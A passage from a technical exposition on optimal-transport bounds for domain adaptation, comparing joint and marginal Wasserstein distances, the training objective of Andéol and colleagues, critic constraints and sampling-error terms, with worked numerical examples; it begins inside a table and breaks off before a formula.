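| (0.1, 1) and (3.9, 0) | 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.975 | 1.036 |

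With the original labels, the move cuts the risk gap to a tenth of its size. With the swapped labels, the same move reduces the marginal distance just as much, but the risk gap grows from 0.75 to 0.975. The joint distance stays above 1, which correctly shows that the domains still conflict.

Three of the four bounds are useless as guarantees. Predictions and labels both lie between 0 and 1 here, so the difference in risk can't exceed 1. The factor √(λ² + 1) is never less than 1, so the theorem can give a tighter limit for this loss only when the joint distance is below 1.

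### Where the bound loses precision

With the original labels, the bound is loose only because of the Cauchy–Schwarz step. Each point moves by 1 in z and keeps its label, so the line before that step bounds the change in loss by λ × 1 = 0.25, which is the true value. Cauchy–Schwarz raises this bound to 1.03. The step is exact only when the features move λ times as far as the label. When only the features move, it multiplies the bound by √(1 + 1/λ²), which is 4.1 for λ = 1/4 and about 100 for λ = 0.01.

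We can avoid this loss by stopping the proof one line earlier and choosing the plan that minimises λ‖z − z′‖ + ‖y − y′‖ instead of the straight-line distance. In the example, the resulting bound equals the risk gap in every row of the table. After the swap, moving a point by 3 in z gives a weighted distance of 0.75, less than the 1.25 for moving it by 1 and changing its label, so the bound is 0.75. Bounds are rarely this exact. This one is exact because f has its maximum slope everywhere and makes no errors on P.

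Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017) used a cost of this kind in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*. Their cost is a constant α times a distance between inputs, plus the loss between labels. In their theory, α depends on how steep the loss and the best labelling function are, but in practice they set it to 1 divided by the largest distance between any two inputs. This worked very well in two of three experiments, although tuning α on held-out data sometimes did better.

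The relative weight of features and labels also affects the direction of training. After the swap, the optimal plan under the straight-line distance pairs each point of Q with a neighbour that has the other label. Reducing the distance along this plan moves Q's points towards those mismatched neighbours, as in the last row of the table, where the joint distance and the bound both fell while the gap grew. Under the weighted cost, the optimal plan pairs points with the same label, so training would move Q's points in the right direction.

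Andéol and colleagues noticed a similar problem in real networks. Representation vectors are usually several orders of magnitude longer than label vectors, so transport depends mostly on the features and very little on the labels. Reducing the joint distance is therefore certain to help only once it brings the bound below the current difference in risk. Until then, the classification loss has to keep the classes in the right places.

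### Bounds based on the marginal distance

Earlier work on domain adaptation used the marginal distance, because the target domain had no labels. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that Andéol and colleagues restate in this form:

|R(P) − R(Q)| ≤ 2λ · (marginal distance) + C.

Here C is the lowest combined error, R(P) + R(Q), that a single classifier with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ can reach on the given representation.

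The proof compares f with the classifier f* that achieves C. Since both have a Lipschitz constant of at most λ, their disagreement |f(z) − f*(z)| has one of at most 2λ. By the dual form, the average disagreement on Q is therefore at most the average disagreement on P plus 2λ times the marginal distance. This step involves no labels. Labels come in when we convert disagreement into risk. On Q, the risk of f is at most its disagreement with f* plus the risk of f*. On P, the disagreement is at most the sum of the two classifiers' risks. Putting these together gives

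risk of f on Q ≤ risk of f on P + 2λ · (marginal distance) + C,

and exchanging P and Q gives the other direction.

Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016) had already proved a bound with the same extra term in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*. They measured distances between inputs with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and limited the size of the loss in the space the kernel defines. As a result, the marginal distance in their bound has no factor 2λ. Shen and colleagues replaced these assumptions with the Lipschitz condition, which is easier to apply to neural networks.

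Training the classifier further cannot reduce C, because C is already the minimum over all permitted classifiers. C can change only if the feature extractor changes, and the marginal distance does not show whether such a change makes C smaller or larger. Redko and colleagues describe two ways minimising the marginal distance can do harm. Transport may send a positive and a negative source example to the same target point, after which no classifier can separate them. Or it may send the positive source examples to the negative target examples, which greatly raises C. They recommend adding a penalty on transport plans that send source examples of different classes to the same target example.

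Shen and colleagues assume that both domains follow the same labelling function, but this doesn't make C small. After the swap in the two-point example, one rule labels every point correctly: 0 at z = 0, 1 at z = 1, 0 at z = 3 and 1 at z = 4. A function with a slope of at most 1/4 can't follow those jumps, so C is 0.75. These are the values for all four cases:

| Points of Q | Risk gap | 2λ × marginal distance | C | Marginal bound | Joint bound |
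|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (3, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.031 |
| (1, 1) and (3, 0) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.458 |
| (0.1, 0) and (3.9, 1) | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.103 |
| (0.1, 1) and (3.9, 0) | 0.975 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 1.025 | 1.036 |

The marginal bound is tighter in every row, but the advantage of the joint bound is that its distance reflects conflict between the labels. In the marginal bound, that conflict appears only in C, so an algorithm that minimises only the marginal distance would not distinguish between the last two rows.

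The joint bound is no better than the marginal bound when two domains contain identical samples with opposite labels, the example Andéol and colleagues use to illustrate the marginal bound's weakness. C is then 1, which they say makes the marginal bound very large. If Q has the points (0, 1) and (4, 0), the marginal bound is 1 and the joint bound is 1.03. Both should be large, because the labels conflict in the same way as when the ones and sevens trade places.

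### What replaces the combined error

The joint distance includes disagreement between labels. If two domains have the same distribution of representations, a transport plan can leave every representation z in place and change only the labels. The joint distance is then at most the average distance between the two domains' label distributions at the same z. If these label distributions also agree, the joint distance is zero, and a classifier that is best for one domain is also best for the other. Andéol and colleagues show that their objective leads to such a classifier, given enough labelled data and a feature extractor that can match both the representations and the labels.

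Goyal and Edwards state that the joint distance is at most the marginal distance plus the average difference between the domains' label distributions at the same z. The swapped example shows that this isn't true in general when the representations don't match exactly. A single rule labels both domains correctly, so the label distributions need not differ at any z, and the bound is the marginal distance, which is 1. But the joint distance is 1.41, because mass that moves even a short way in z can arrive where the label is different. The inequality requires the additional condition that labels change only slowly with z.

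Using the joint distance removes C from the bound, but computing that distance requires labels from both domains. Courty and colleagues had no target labels and used the classifier's own predictions instead, so the combined error returns as a separate term in their theorem. The theorem also includes a term for the probability that labels change faster than the Lipschitz condition permits. Methods for partly labelled domains face the same difficulty wherever they fill in a missing label with a prediction.

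If every domain has some labels, we can also estimate an upper limit on C, since C is at most R(P) + R(Q) for any permitted classifier we have trained. But with this estimate, the marginal bound is pointless as a guarantee, because the gap between the two risks can never exceed their sum. The sum alone therefore gives a tighter upper limit on the gap than the sum with anything added to it.

### Accuracy and cross-entropy

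The theorem doesn't apply directly to accuracy, because the loss that counts errors jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose every example has the label 0, all of P is at z = 1.9 and all of Q is at z = 2.1, and the classifier again assigns label 1 the probability f(z) = z/4. It outputs 0.475 on P and 0.525 on Q. The joint distance is 0.2, and the risk gap for the absolute loss is only 0.05. But if the classifier always predicts the label it gives the higher probability, its accuracy is 100% on P and 0% on Q.

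Goyal and Edwards bound an error rate by having the classifier draw its label at random according to the predicted probabilities. If the right label has a probability of 0.8, the classifier makes an error 20% of the time. This error rate changes gradually with the prediction. They prove that it differs between two domains by at most the joint distance times the larger of ρ and 1. Here ρ is a Lipschitz constant of the classifier, with the change in its output measured by adding up the changes in all its class probabilities. For two classes, the absolute loss in the examples above equals this error rate.

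A low risk on the worst-served domain also limits the error rate of an ordinary classifier, which always picks the most probable label. Whenever that label is wrong, the right label has a probability of at most one half, so a classifier that draws its label at random from the predicted probabilities would be wrong at least half the time. The ordinary classifier's error rate is therefore at most twice that of the random one. If the random classifier has an error rate of 10% on its worst domain, the ordinary one is at least 80% accurate on every domain. A small difference in risk between domains does not guarantee this unless the mean risk is also low.

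Another option is to replace the count of errors with a loss that is never smaller than the count but has a limited slope. The earlier analysis that Wang and colleagues improve on used the ramp loss, which is 1 for every error and falls linearly to 0 as correct answers become more confident.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has a finite Lipschitz constant only if the predicted probabilities stay above some fixed positive value. Its slope has size 1/p, where p is the predicted probability of the right label, and this grows without limit as p approaches zero. If no probability falls below 0.01, κ can be as large as 100, and the bound is then 100 times as large as for the absolute loss. However, the loss in the bound doesn't have to be the one used in training, so we can train a classifier with cross-entropy and apply the theorem to its absolute loss.

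The classifier's Lipschitz constant can also be large. Shen and colleagues argue that the condition on it is mild, since the usual neural network layers are Lipschitz and regularisation keeps the weights from growing too large. But the constants of successive layers multiply. Two layers that each stretch distances up to tenfold allow λ to be as large as 100, and a joint distance of 0.01 then doesn't rule out any risk gap between 0 and 1.

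## Turning the bound into a training objective

The bound on the risk gap depends on the joint distance, and estimating a joint distance requires labels, which most examples usually lack. To simulate this shortage in a digit experiment, Andéol and colleagues kept the labels of only 1,000 images from each collection, or 1.7% of the MNIST images and 1.4% of the SVHN images. An estimate from the labelled images alone would ignore nearly all the data and would be very inaccurate in a representation space with many dimensions. Andéol and colleagues therefore used the classifier's predictions in place of the missing labels and worked out how much wrong predictions can distort the distance.

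### Filling in missing labels

Let P be the true joint distribution of one domain, and let α be the share of its examples that have labels. Let P_f be the distribution of the pairs (z, f(z)), where the classifier's output takes the place of the true label. The inferred distribution is a mixture of the two:

P̃ = αP + (1 − α)P_f.

The other domain has a labelled share β and an inferred distribution Q̃ = βQ + (1 − β)Q_f. The theory allows a different classifier for each domain, but the training method uses the same one for both. The mixture is valid only if the labelled examples are a random sample of their domain. If pathologists label only the clearest slides, the labelled part doesn't follow P, and the argument below fails.

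Theorem 1 of Andéol and colleagues relates the true distance to the inferred one. By the triangle inequality, going from P to Q directly is never longer than going through P̃ and Q̃:

W(P, Q) ≤ W(P, P̃) + W(P̃, Q̃) + W(Q̃, Q).

The first and last terms follow from the dual form. For any function g, the average over P̃ is α times the average over P plus 1 − α times the average over P_f. So the averages of g over P̃ and P differ by exactly 1 − α times as much as its averages over P_f and P. Taking the maximum over all g with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 gives W(P̃, P) = (1 − α)W(P_f, P). In terms of transport, the labelled share is already in place and only the rest has to move. The theorem follows:

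W(P, Q) ≤ W(P̃, Q̃) + (1 − α)W(P, P_f) + (1 − β)W(Q, Q_f).

The last two terms measure the classifier's labelling error on each domain.

The two-point example from the previous section shows how these terms divide the work. P has half its mass at (0, 0) and half at (4, 1), and the classifier is again f(z) = z/4. It labels P perfectly, so P̃ = P. Suppose that a tenth of Q's examples have labels:

| Points of Q | True joint distance | Distance between inferred distributions | Labelling-error term for Q | Upper bound |
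|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (3, 1) | 1 | 1.028 | 0.225 | 1.253 |
| (1, 1) and (3, 0) | 1.414 | 1.069 | 0.675 | 1.744 |
| (0.1, 0) and (3.9, 1) | 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| (0.1, 1) and (3.9, 0) | 1.005 | 0.193 | 0.878 | 1.071 |

In the last row, Q's labels conflict with P's, and the true distance is about 1. But the distance between the inferred distributions is only 0.193, because nine tenths of Q's labels come from a classifier that is systematically wrong about Q. Nearly all of the conflict appears in the labelling-error term.

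This happens whenever labels are scarce. If no example has a label, the critic compares pairs (z, f(z)) from one domain with pairs (z, f(z)) from the other. Moving a representation by a distance t changes the classifier's output by at most λt, so the distance between P_f and Q_f is at most √(λ² + 1) times the marginal distance. With a classifier that changes slowly, like the one here, the joint critic measures little more than a marginal critic would. A steep classifier allows a larger difference, but the critic's second input is still a function of the first, so only true labels can show that a class lies in different places in the two domains.

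### Bounding the labelling error with a loss

The labelling error W(P, P_f) is itself a Wasserstein distance to a distribution that nobody can observe in full, so Andéol and colleagues bound it by ordinary losses. For a numerical label, leave every z where it is and move the label from y to f(z). This is a valid transport plan, and its cost is the mean absolute error:

W(P, P_f) ≤ E|y − f(z)|.

For classes, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

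W(P, P_f) ≤ D · √(½ · E[KL(true label distribution at z ‖ predicted label distribution at z)]).

Here D is the diameter of the space of representations and labels, the largest distance between any two of its points.

The preprint proves this in two steps. The first uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the smallest share of mass that must move to turn one into the other. No mass travels further than D, so the Wasserstein distance is at most D times that share. The second uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the share to the square root of half the divergence. Since P and P_f have the same distribution of z, the divergence between them is the average divergence between their label distributions. If z determines the label, that average equals the cross-entropy loss.

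The resulting bound is very loose. With a diameter of 15 and a divergence of 0.1, it is 15 × √0.05 ≈ 3.4. A diameter of 15 is realistic, since Andéol and colleagues pushed the distances between different digits towards roughly that value in one experiment. In the same experiment, they measured joint distances of 3.4 to 3.9 between the two domains, so the allowance for labelling errors on a single domain could be as large as the distance itself.

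Most of the slack comes from the diameter, which allows for mass that crosses the whole representation space. Correcting a label doesn't require moving z, and if only the label changes, no mass travels further than √2, the distance between two labels. A cross-entropy of 0.1 means the average probability of the right label is at least e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, so a classifier that draws its labels at random from its predicted probabilities is wrong at most 9.5% of the time. The labelling error is then at most 0.095 × 1.41 ≈ 0.13. This is about 25 times smaller than 3.4 and, unlike the published bound, doesn't grow with the scale of the representation.

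Even the tighter versions can't guarantee much about the risk gap when labels are scarce. For the absolute loss, the mean absolute error on a domain is its risk. Inserting Theorem 1 into the bound on the risk gap therefore gives

|R(P) − R(Q)| ≤ √(λ² + 1) · [W(P̃, Q̃) + (1 − α)R(P) + (1 − β)R(Q)].

If α and β are close to zero, the right side is at least about R(P) + R(Q), which the gap can't exceed anyway. The inequality is more useful for designing a training objective, because it contains quantities that a network can reduce.

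At the other extreme, when every example has a label, α and β are 1 and both labelling-error terms vanish. The inferred distributions are then the true ones, and Theorem 1 reduces to W(P, Q) ≤ W(P, Q). A classification loss no longer helps to bound the distance, but the objective still needs one to train the classifier.

### The objective and the algorithm

The objective combines the critic's estimate of the inferred distance with a classification loss for each domain:

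minimise over Φ and f, maximise over g: Δ(g) + w_P · L_P + w_Q · L_Q.

Here the critic g is a 1-Lipschitz function of z and the label. Δ(g) is the average of g over the first domain's examples minus its average over the second's. L_P and L_Q are the classification losses, and w_P and w_Q are their weights. By the dual form, the largest possible Δ(g) is the distance between the two inferred samples. Training the feature extractor Φ to lower that maximum brings the domains closer together, and the two losses keep the classes separate.

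Each training step of Andéol and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images from each domain and compute their representations with Φ.
2. Where an image has no label, use the classifier's output f(z) instead.
3. Pass the representations and labels to the critic through a gradient reversal layer, and compute Δ.
4. Compute the classification losses, multiply them by their weights and add them to Δ.
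5. Update all the networks by one step of gradient descent on this sum.

Gradient descent alone would train every network to lower the same number, but the critic and the feature extractor must push Δ in opposite directions. The gradient reversal layer makes this possible by passing values forward unchanged and multiplying the gradients that come back by −1. The critic therefore learns to make Δ as negative as possible, while the feature extractor learns to raise it towards zero. The objective uses the opposite sign, but this makes no difference because −g satisfies the Lipschitz condition whenever g does, so the lowest possible Δ is minus the distance.

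In the earlier example where the representations average 1.5 on MNIST and 3 on SVHN, the critic g(z) = z gives a Δ of −1.5. The reversed gradient raises the MNIST representations and lowers the SVHN ones, so the averages approach each other. The critic adjusts to the remaining difference in the next step.

The algorithm also reverses the gradients that reach the inferred labels. Unlike true labels, inferred labels depend on the classifier, so training can also reduce the distance by changing the classifier's predictions. This favours a similar mix of predicted classes in both domains, even if the true mixes differ.

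Inferred labels contribute nothing to the classification loss, because comparing f(z) with itself gives a divergence of zero. To make further use of the unlabelled images, Andéol and colleagues suggest adding two losses that do not involve the distance between domains. Conditional entropy minimisation rewards confident predictions, and virtual adversarial training penalises predictions that change when an image changes very slightly.

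Both the journal version and the preprint misprint the formula for the classification loss. The journal version reverses the arguments of the divergence, which would make the loss infinite whenever the classifier gave a wrong class any probability. The preprint has the arguments in the right order but omits a minus sign. The proofs and the description of the experiments make clear that the intended loss is cross-entropy.

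### Where the objective departs from the bound

To match the bound, the classification loss on the first domain would need a weight of (1 − α)D, which is about 15 times the critic's weight when labels are few and the diameter D is 15. The journal version sets every weight to one. The preprint also gives the classification losses a weight of one but gives the critic a weight of 0.1, and this ten-to-one ratio happens to be closer to the theory. The two versions report different weights even where they report the same accuracies.

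The exact theoretical weights would not work with full labels, because the classification loss would have zero weight. If the classes were equally common in both domains, a feature extractor could then reduce the joint distance to zero by mapping every image to one point, and nothing in the objective would penalize this.

The objective also drops the square root from the bound. For a divergence of 0.1, the root of half the divergence is 0.22, so the objective no longer bounds the true distance, even with the theoretical weights. We can repair this, because the square root curve lies below each of its tangents. The tangent at 0.1 shows that

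√(KL/2) ≤ 1.12 · KL + 0.11.

The constant 0.11 has no effect on training, so minimising the plain divergence with a suitable weight minimises an upper bound. But the right weight depends on where the tangent touches the curve. At a divergence of 0.01, the right weight is 3.5 instead of 1.12, so a fixed weight gives the classifier's loss too little weight as that loss becomes small.

The effect of a weight also depends on the share of examples that are labelled, because the published loss divides by the number of all examples, including unlabelled ones, which contribute zero. If a batch reflects an MNIST sample with 1,000 labels among 60,000 images, its loss will average one sixtieth of the mean loss on labelled images. The same weight would have a larger effect in batches with a larger share of labelled images.

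In one digit experiment, Andéol and colleagues added a final pass through the data without the critic. They weighted the classification loss by 0.25 on MNIST and 0.75 on SVHN, because the network made more errors on SVHN. This step directly favours the worse-served domain, but nothing in it keeps the representations aligned, and the researchers note that it weakens the alignment.

### Comparing domains class by class

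A single joint critic can lower the distance by matching images of different classes, because changing a label costs only √2 however far apart the representations are. The preprint therefore proposes a critic with a separate output for each class. For class y, it measures

W_y = maximum over g_y of E[g_y(z) · P̃(y | z)] − E[g_y(z) · Q̃(y | z)],

where each g_y has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the two averages run over the representations of the first and the second domain. The factor P̃(y | z) is the probability that the example belongs to class y: 1 or 0 if it has a label, and the classifier's estimate if not. The sum of W_y over all classes is an upper bound on the joint distance between the inferred distributions, because choosing a separate function for each class can only raise the maximum.

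In the earlier example, where the ones and sevens of MNIST and SVHN trade places between 0 and 3, the joint distance is only 1.41. Labels can't change under the per-class critic, so the ones and the sevens, each half the mass, must all move by 3, which gives a total of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3. Reducing this total correctly moves ones towards ones and sevens towards sevens.

Under this formula, W_y is infinite when class y is more common in one domain than in the other. Adding a constant c to g_y doesn't change its steepness, but it adds c times the difference in the class's share to W_y, and nothing limits c. A network's estimate of W_y stays finite, but it can keep growing regardless of where the representations lie. The journal version returns to a single joint critic.

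Comparing the class frequencies separately removes this problem. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, prove such a bound for one domain i against a mixture of the others, which we can call the rest:

R_i ≤ R_rest + Σ |p_i(c) − p_rest(c)| · R_rest,c + K · Σ p_i(c) · W(P_i,c , P_rest,c).

Both sums run over the classes c. Here p(c) is the share of class c, P_i,c is the distribution of its representations in domain i, R_rest,c is the risk of the rest on that class, and K is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of z. The bound holds because the risk on domain i is an average of its risks on the separate classes, weighted by p_i. For each class, replacing domain i with the rest changes the risk by at most K times the Wasserstein distance. The first sum covers the remaining difference, which comes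 from weighting the classes by p_i rather than p_rest.

Suppose tumours appear in 30% of one hospital's slides and 10% of the others', and the risk at the other hospitals is 0.2 on tumours and 0.05 on healthy tissue. If each class looks the same everywhere, the second sum in the bound is zero. The first is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05. The true increase in risk is only 0.03, because the hospital has a smaller share of healthy slides, so the healthy-tissue term should be subtracted, but the bound takes absolute values and adds it. If both classes had a low risk, the difference in tumour frequency would hardly matter.

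Yeom and colleagues want to generalise to unseen domains, so they hold out each training domain in turn. But the inequality applies to any domain, including one that the classifier trains on. The inequality separates differences in class frequency from differences in appearance, and only differences in appearance are a reason to move representations.

The training method uses a loss that pulls each representation towards the average representation of its class in the other domains and away from the averages of other classes, rather than estimating the Wasserstein distances. A second theorem, meant to justify this loss, bounds the weighted sum of the class distances by the sum of the loss, a measure of how widely each class is scattered, and the diameter of the representation space. But no Wasserstein distance can exceed the diameter of its space, and the other two terms are never negative,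 so the theorem would be true whatever the loss was. It therefore gives no reason to expect that reducing the loss will reduce the distances, and any support for the loss has to come from experiments.

All class-by-class methods depend on correct labels. If the classifier labels one domain's sevens as ones, the comparison will pull those sevens towards the other domain's ones.

### Solving for the plan

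Instead of training a critic, one can compute the transport plan and use it to train the classifier. Courty and colleagues did this for domain adaptation. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. With the classifier fixed, it finds the cheapest plan under their combined cost for inputs and labels, with the classifier's predictions as the target labels. With the plan fixed, it refits the classifier by minimising

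Σ γ(i, j) · L(y_i, f(x_j)).

Each target example x_j receives the labels of the source examples that the plan connects to it, weighted by the mass γ(i, j) on each connection. In the method of Andéol and colleagues, the classifier itself supplies the missing labels, and the critic transfers none. Transferring labels through a plan can correct the classifier's wrong guesses, but it also teaches the classifier wrong labels when the plan matches examples badly.

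The method needs no Lipschitz constraint, and Courty and colleagues proved that the alternation converges. But a plan between the full MNIST and SVHN training sets would have about 4.4 billion entries. The method also compares inputs instead of their representations.

Damodaran, Kellenberger and colleagues (2018), in *DeepJDOT*, addressed both problems by computing a plan between the representations in each small batch. They solved for the plan with the networks fixed, then updated the feature extractor and classifier with the plan fixed. They noticed that the original objective depends only on predictions for the target, so the classifier could get worse on the source without penalty. To prevent this, they added the ordinary classification loss on the source. That term is essential for domain invariance, where the source matters as much as the target.

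A plan computed on a small batch can pair examples that the full plan would not. If a batch has five sevens from one domain and two from the other, a plan that must move all the mass has to send at least three sevens to other digits. Averaging over many batches doesn't remove these pairings. Damodaran and colleagues acknowledge the error but suggest that it may help by spreading mass among neighbouring examples.

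Later methods change the transport plan itself. For example, *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies DeepJDOT to radiation measurements, with separate weights for distance and label agreement. It uses Sinkhorn iterations, which find a slightly blurred plan quickly. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) briefly surveys plans that need not move all the mass, which reduces errors from small batches, and plans that use a mask to keep transport within classes. *Learning Transferable Representations Across Distributional Shifts via Koopman Operator and Optimal Transport* (2026) instead allows mass to cross between classes and includes the amount that crosses as an error term in its theory.

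### More than two domains

With k domains, the most direct extension adds up the distances between all pairs. This takes k(k − 1)/2 critics, which is six for four domains but 52,003 for the 323 cameras in the wildlife dataset of Koh and colleagues. For a collection of office photographs with four domains, Andéol and colleagues instead trained a separate network on each of the six pairs and averaged the accuracies. This doesn't produce a single classifier for all four domains.

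For PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they used one critic per domain to compare that domain with the other three together. This needs only k critics for k domains and suits the aim of protecting the worst-served domain. If all domains count equally, the risk R_i on domain i exceeds the mean risk by exactly (k − 1)/k times the difference between R_i and the mean risk of the other domains. The two-domain theorem bounds this difference by κ√(λ² + 1) times the joint distance between domain i and the others combined. By the mixture lemma, that distance is at most the average of domain i's distances to each of the others, so the resulting bound is at least as tight as one based on the largest distance between any pair.

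Comparing only one domain with the rest can hide differences among the others. Suppose all examples have the same label, one domain lies at 0, another at 10, and a third has half its mass at each point. The third domain is identical to an equal mixture of the other two, so its critic measures a distance of zero. But the first two domains are each 7.5 away from the equal mixture of their other two. If all k distances are zero, every domain is identical to the equal mixture of the others, so all the domains must be the same.

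A third approach compares every domain with a common centre, the Wasserstein barycentre, which is the distribution with the lowest average transport cost to all the domains. If every domain is within a distance d of the centre, any two domains are within 2d of each other, so k distances are again enough. Andéol and colleagues suggested barycentres in their preprint as a way to extend their theory.

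*Barycentric-Alignment and Reconstruction Loss Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Lyu, Ishwar and colleagues, 2021) builds a training objective on this idea. The objective is the sum of three losses: the classification loss, the distance from the domains to their barycentre, and the error of a second network that reconstructs the input from z. The distance is Wasserstein-2, which averages squared distances before taking the square root, and it is computed between representations without using labels. The reconstruction loss comes from the paper's bound on the risk in an unseen domain, where it helps replace the combined error that other methods leave out of training. However, it makes domain invariance harder to achieve. To reconstruct a house-number photograph, z must retain the colours and the background, which reveal the image's domain.

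In *Beyond Mapping*, Sad Saoud, Ngolè Mboula and Slimani (2026) compute a labelled barycentre of several source domains and a transport plan from it to each source and to an unlabelled target. They treat the plans as a network in which each example is a node and the mass moved between two examples is the strength of their link. They then assign coordinates to the nodes so that strongly linked examples lie close together, and train a classifier on the barycentre's nodes. This produces a shared representation without a critic or a trained feature extractor. But only examples in the network have coordinates, and the researchers leave placing new ones to future work.

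## Estimating the distance and fixing its scale

The training algorithm lowers the difference between a critic's average outputs on the two domains, and never computes the joint distance itself. If the critic has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, this difference is only a lower bound on the distance between the two samples. For example, if the critic gives every input the same output, the difference is zero for any pair of domains. Bounding the risk gap requires an upper bound on the distance, so a small difference does not guarantee a small risk gap.

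### Limiting a critic's steepness

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix. The spectral norm of the matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and therefore the distance between two inputs.

Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic by weight clipping, which forces every weight back into the interval from −0.01 to 0.01 during training. This guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant but leaves its value unknown. For example, a 128 by 128 matrix has a spectral norm of 1.28 if every weight is 0.01, but only about 0.23 if weights of the same size have random signs. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), Gulrajani and colleagues fully trained clipped critics on simple artificial distributions and found that the critics learned extremely simple functions, which missed the finer structure of the data.

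Gulrajani and colleagues proposed a gradient penalty instead. Along the lines on which the optimal plan moves mass, the best critic has a slope of exactly 1. Since nobody knows the optimal plan during training, the method picks random pairs with one example from each domain, chooses a random point r on the line between them, and has the critic maximise

Δ(g) − 10 · average of (‖slope of g at r‖ − 1)².

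The penalty discourages steep slopes but doesn't prevent them, so the estimated distance can be too high. Suppose all of P's mass is at 0, all of Q's is at 10, and the critic has slope s. Training maximises 10s − 10(s − 1)², which gives s = 1.5 and an estimate of 15 when the true distance is 10. The method also takes extra computation and tuning, as Kwon and colleagues point out in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (2021).

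Andéol and colleagues used spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. No layer can then stretch distances, so the critic has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But the method also rules out some functions within this limit. In the earlier example, P has all its mass at 0 and Q has half at −1 and half at 1, so the distance is 1 and the best critic is |z|. A network can build |z| from two hidden units, one that outputs z when z is positive and one that outputs −z when z is negative. The weights into these units, (1, −1), and the weights out of them, (1, 1), each have a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both by √2 leaves |z|/2, which gives an estimate of 0.5 for the distance. No critic with a single hidden layer of such units can do better under spectral normalisation.

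### Readings compared with known distances

Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, compared critics with an exact solver. From each of three image collections they took two sets of 512 images, trained small critics for 500 steps, and read off the distance between the full sets:

| Images | Exact solver | c-transform | Gradient penalty | Weight clipping |
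|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12.65 | 12.64 | 4.21 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 24.78 | 24.77 | 11.10 | 4.00 |
| CelebA (faces) | 43.07 | 43.06 | 28.17 | 20.93 |

The c-transform needs no limit on the critic's slope. The critic g assigns values only to the points a of the first sample. Each point b of the second sample then gets the lowest value of ‖a − b‖ − g(a) over all a. For any g, the average of g over the first sample plus the average of these lowest values over the second never exceeds the distance between the samples.

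Part of the shortfall in the other two columns comes from short training. In a longer run on CIFAR-10, neither the penalised nor the clipped critic had fully converged after 15,000 steps. Training on batches of 64 images instead of all 512 lowered the gradient-penalty estimate for MNIST from 4.21 to 1.49. Mallasto and colleagues did not test spectral normalisation.

They also used each type of critic to train networks that generate faces. The c-transform estimated the distance between batches best but produced blurry faces, while the gradient penalty produced the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same pattern in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021), so a critic can be useful for training even when its estimate of the distance is wrong.

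One explanation is that training uses only the critic's slope, which determines the direction in which each representation moves. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, tested the slopes as well as the readings, using pairs of distributions whose distance and best critic they knew in advance. To make each pair, they chose a function u with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and moved each point of a distribution along a line on which u falls at the maximum rate of 1. The average fall in u then equals the average distance moved. By duality, this value is the Wasserstein distance and u is a best critic.

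Korotin and colleagues built such pairs in 2 to 128 dimensions and for images with 3,072 and 12,288 dimensions. None of the methods measured the distance reliably in high dimensions, with estimates both too high and too low. The estimated slopes were better. On faces, the gradient penalty gave directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarities for spectral normalisation and weight clipping were positive but clearly lower. The method of Kwon and colleagues estimated the distance between sets of faces meaningfully, but its directions were almost at right angles to the correct ones.

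Korotin and colleagues conclude that these critics estimate the distance poorly but can still help to minimise it. They caution that their artificial pairs may not resemble the distributions that arise in practice. The results suggest that a spectrally normalised critic can move representations towards domain invariance, though a gradient penalty might do so more accurately. Andéol and colleagues computed the distances they report with a separate optimal transport solver, so those distances don't depend on the critic's estimates.

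### Sample size

Even an exact solver measures only the distance between samples. If Mallasto and colleagues drew both sets of MNIST images at random from the same collection, both sets come from the same distribution, and the true distance is zero. The solver's 12.65 would then arise entirely because the two samples contain different images.

The published theorem of Andéol and colleagues allows for sampling error. For samples of N_P and N_Q labelled examples, it adds this term to the distance between the samples:

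√((2/ψ′) · log(1/δ)) · (1/√N_P + 1/√N_Q).

Here δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and ψ′ is a constant below √2. With 1,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.13, and four times as many examples would halve it. But the theorem requires each sample to have at least N₀ · (1/δ)^(d+2) examples (strictly, the exponent must be slightly larger), where d is the number of dimensions of the representation and label together and N₀ is an unknown constant. For δ = 0.05, (1/δ)^(d+2) is 160,000 when d = 2, about 4 × 10¹⁵ when d = 10 and about 10¹³³ when d = 100.

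The proof also relies on an earlier result that requires a sample size N of at least N₀ · (1/ε)^(d+2), which depends on the desired accuracy ε, not on δ. Andéol and colleagues set ε in proportion to 1/√N, so the required sample size grows as N^((d+2)/2), faster than N. Large samples therefore fail this requirement, and the proof does not establish the error term.

We can repair the bound with a different argument. The distance between two samples is, on average, at least as large as the distance between the domains, because the best critic for the samples can also exploit accidental differences between them. Replacing one of N examples changes the sample distance by at most D/N, where D is the diameter of the space. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits the random variation of such quantities, then gives

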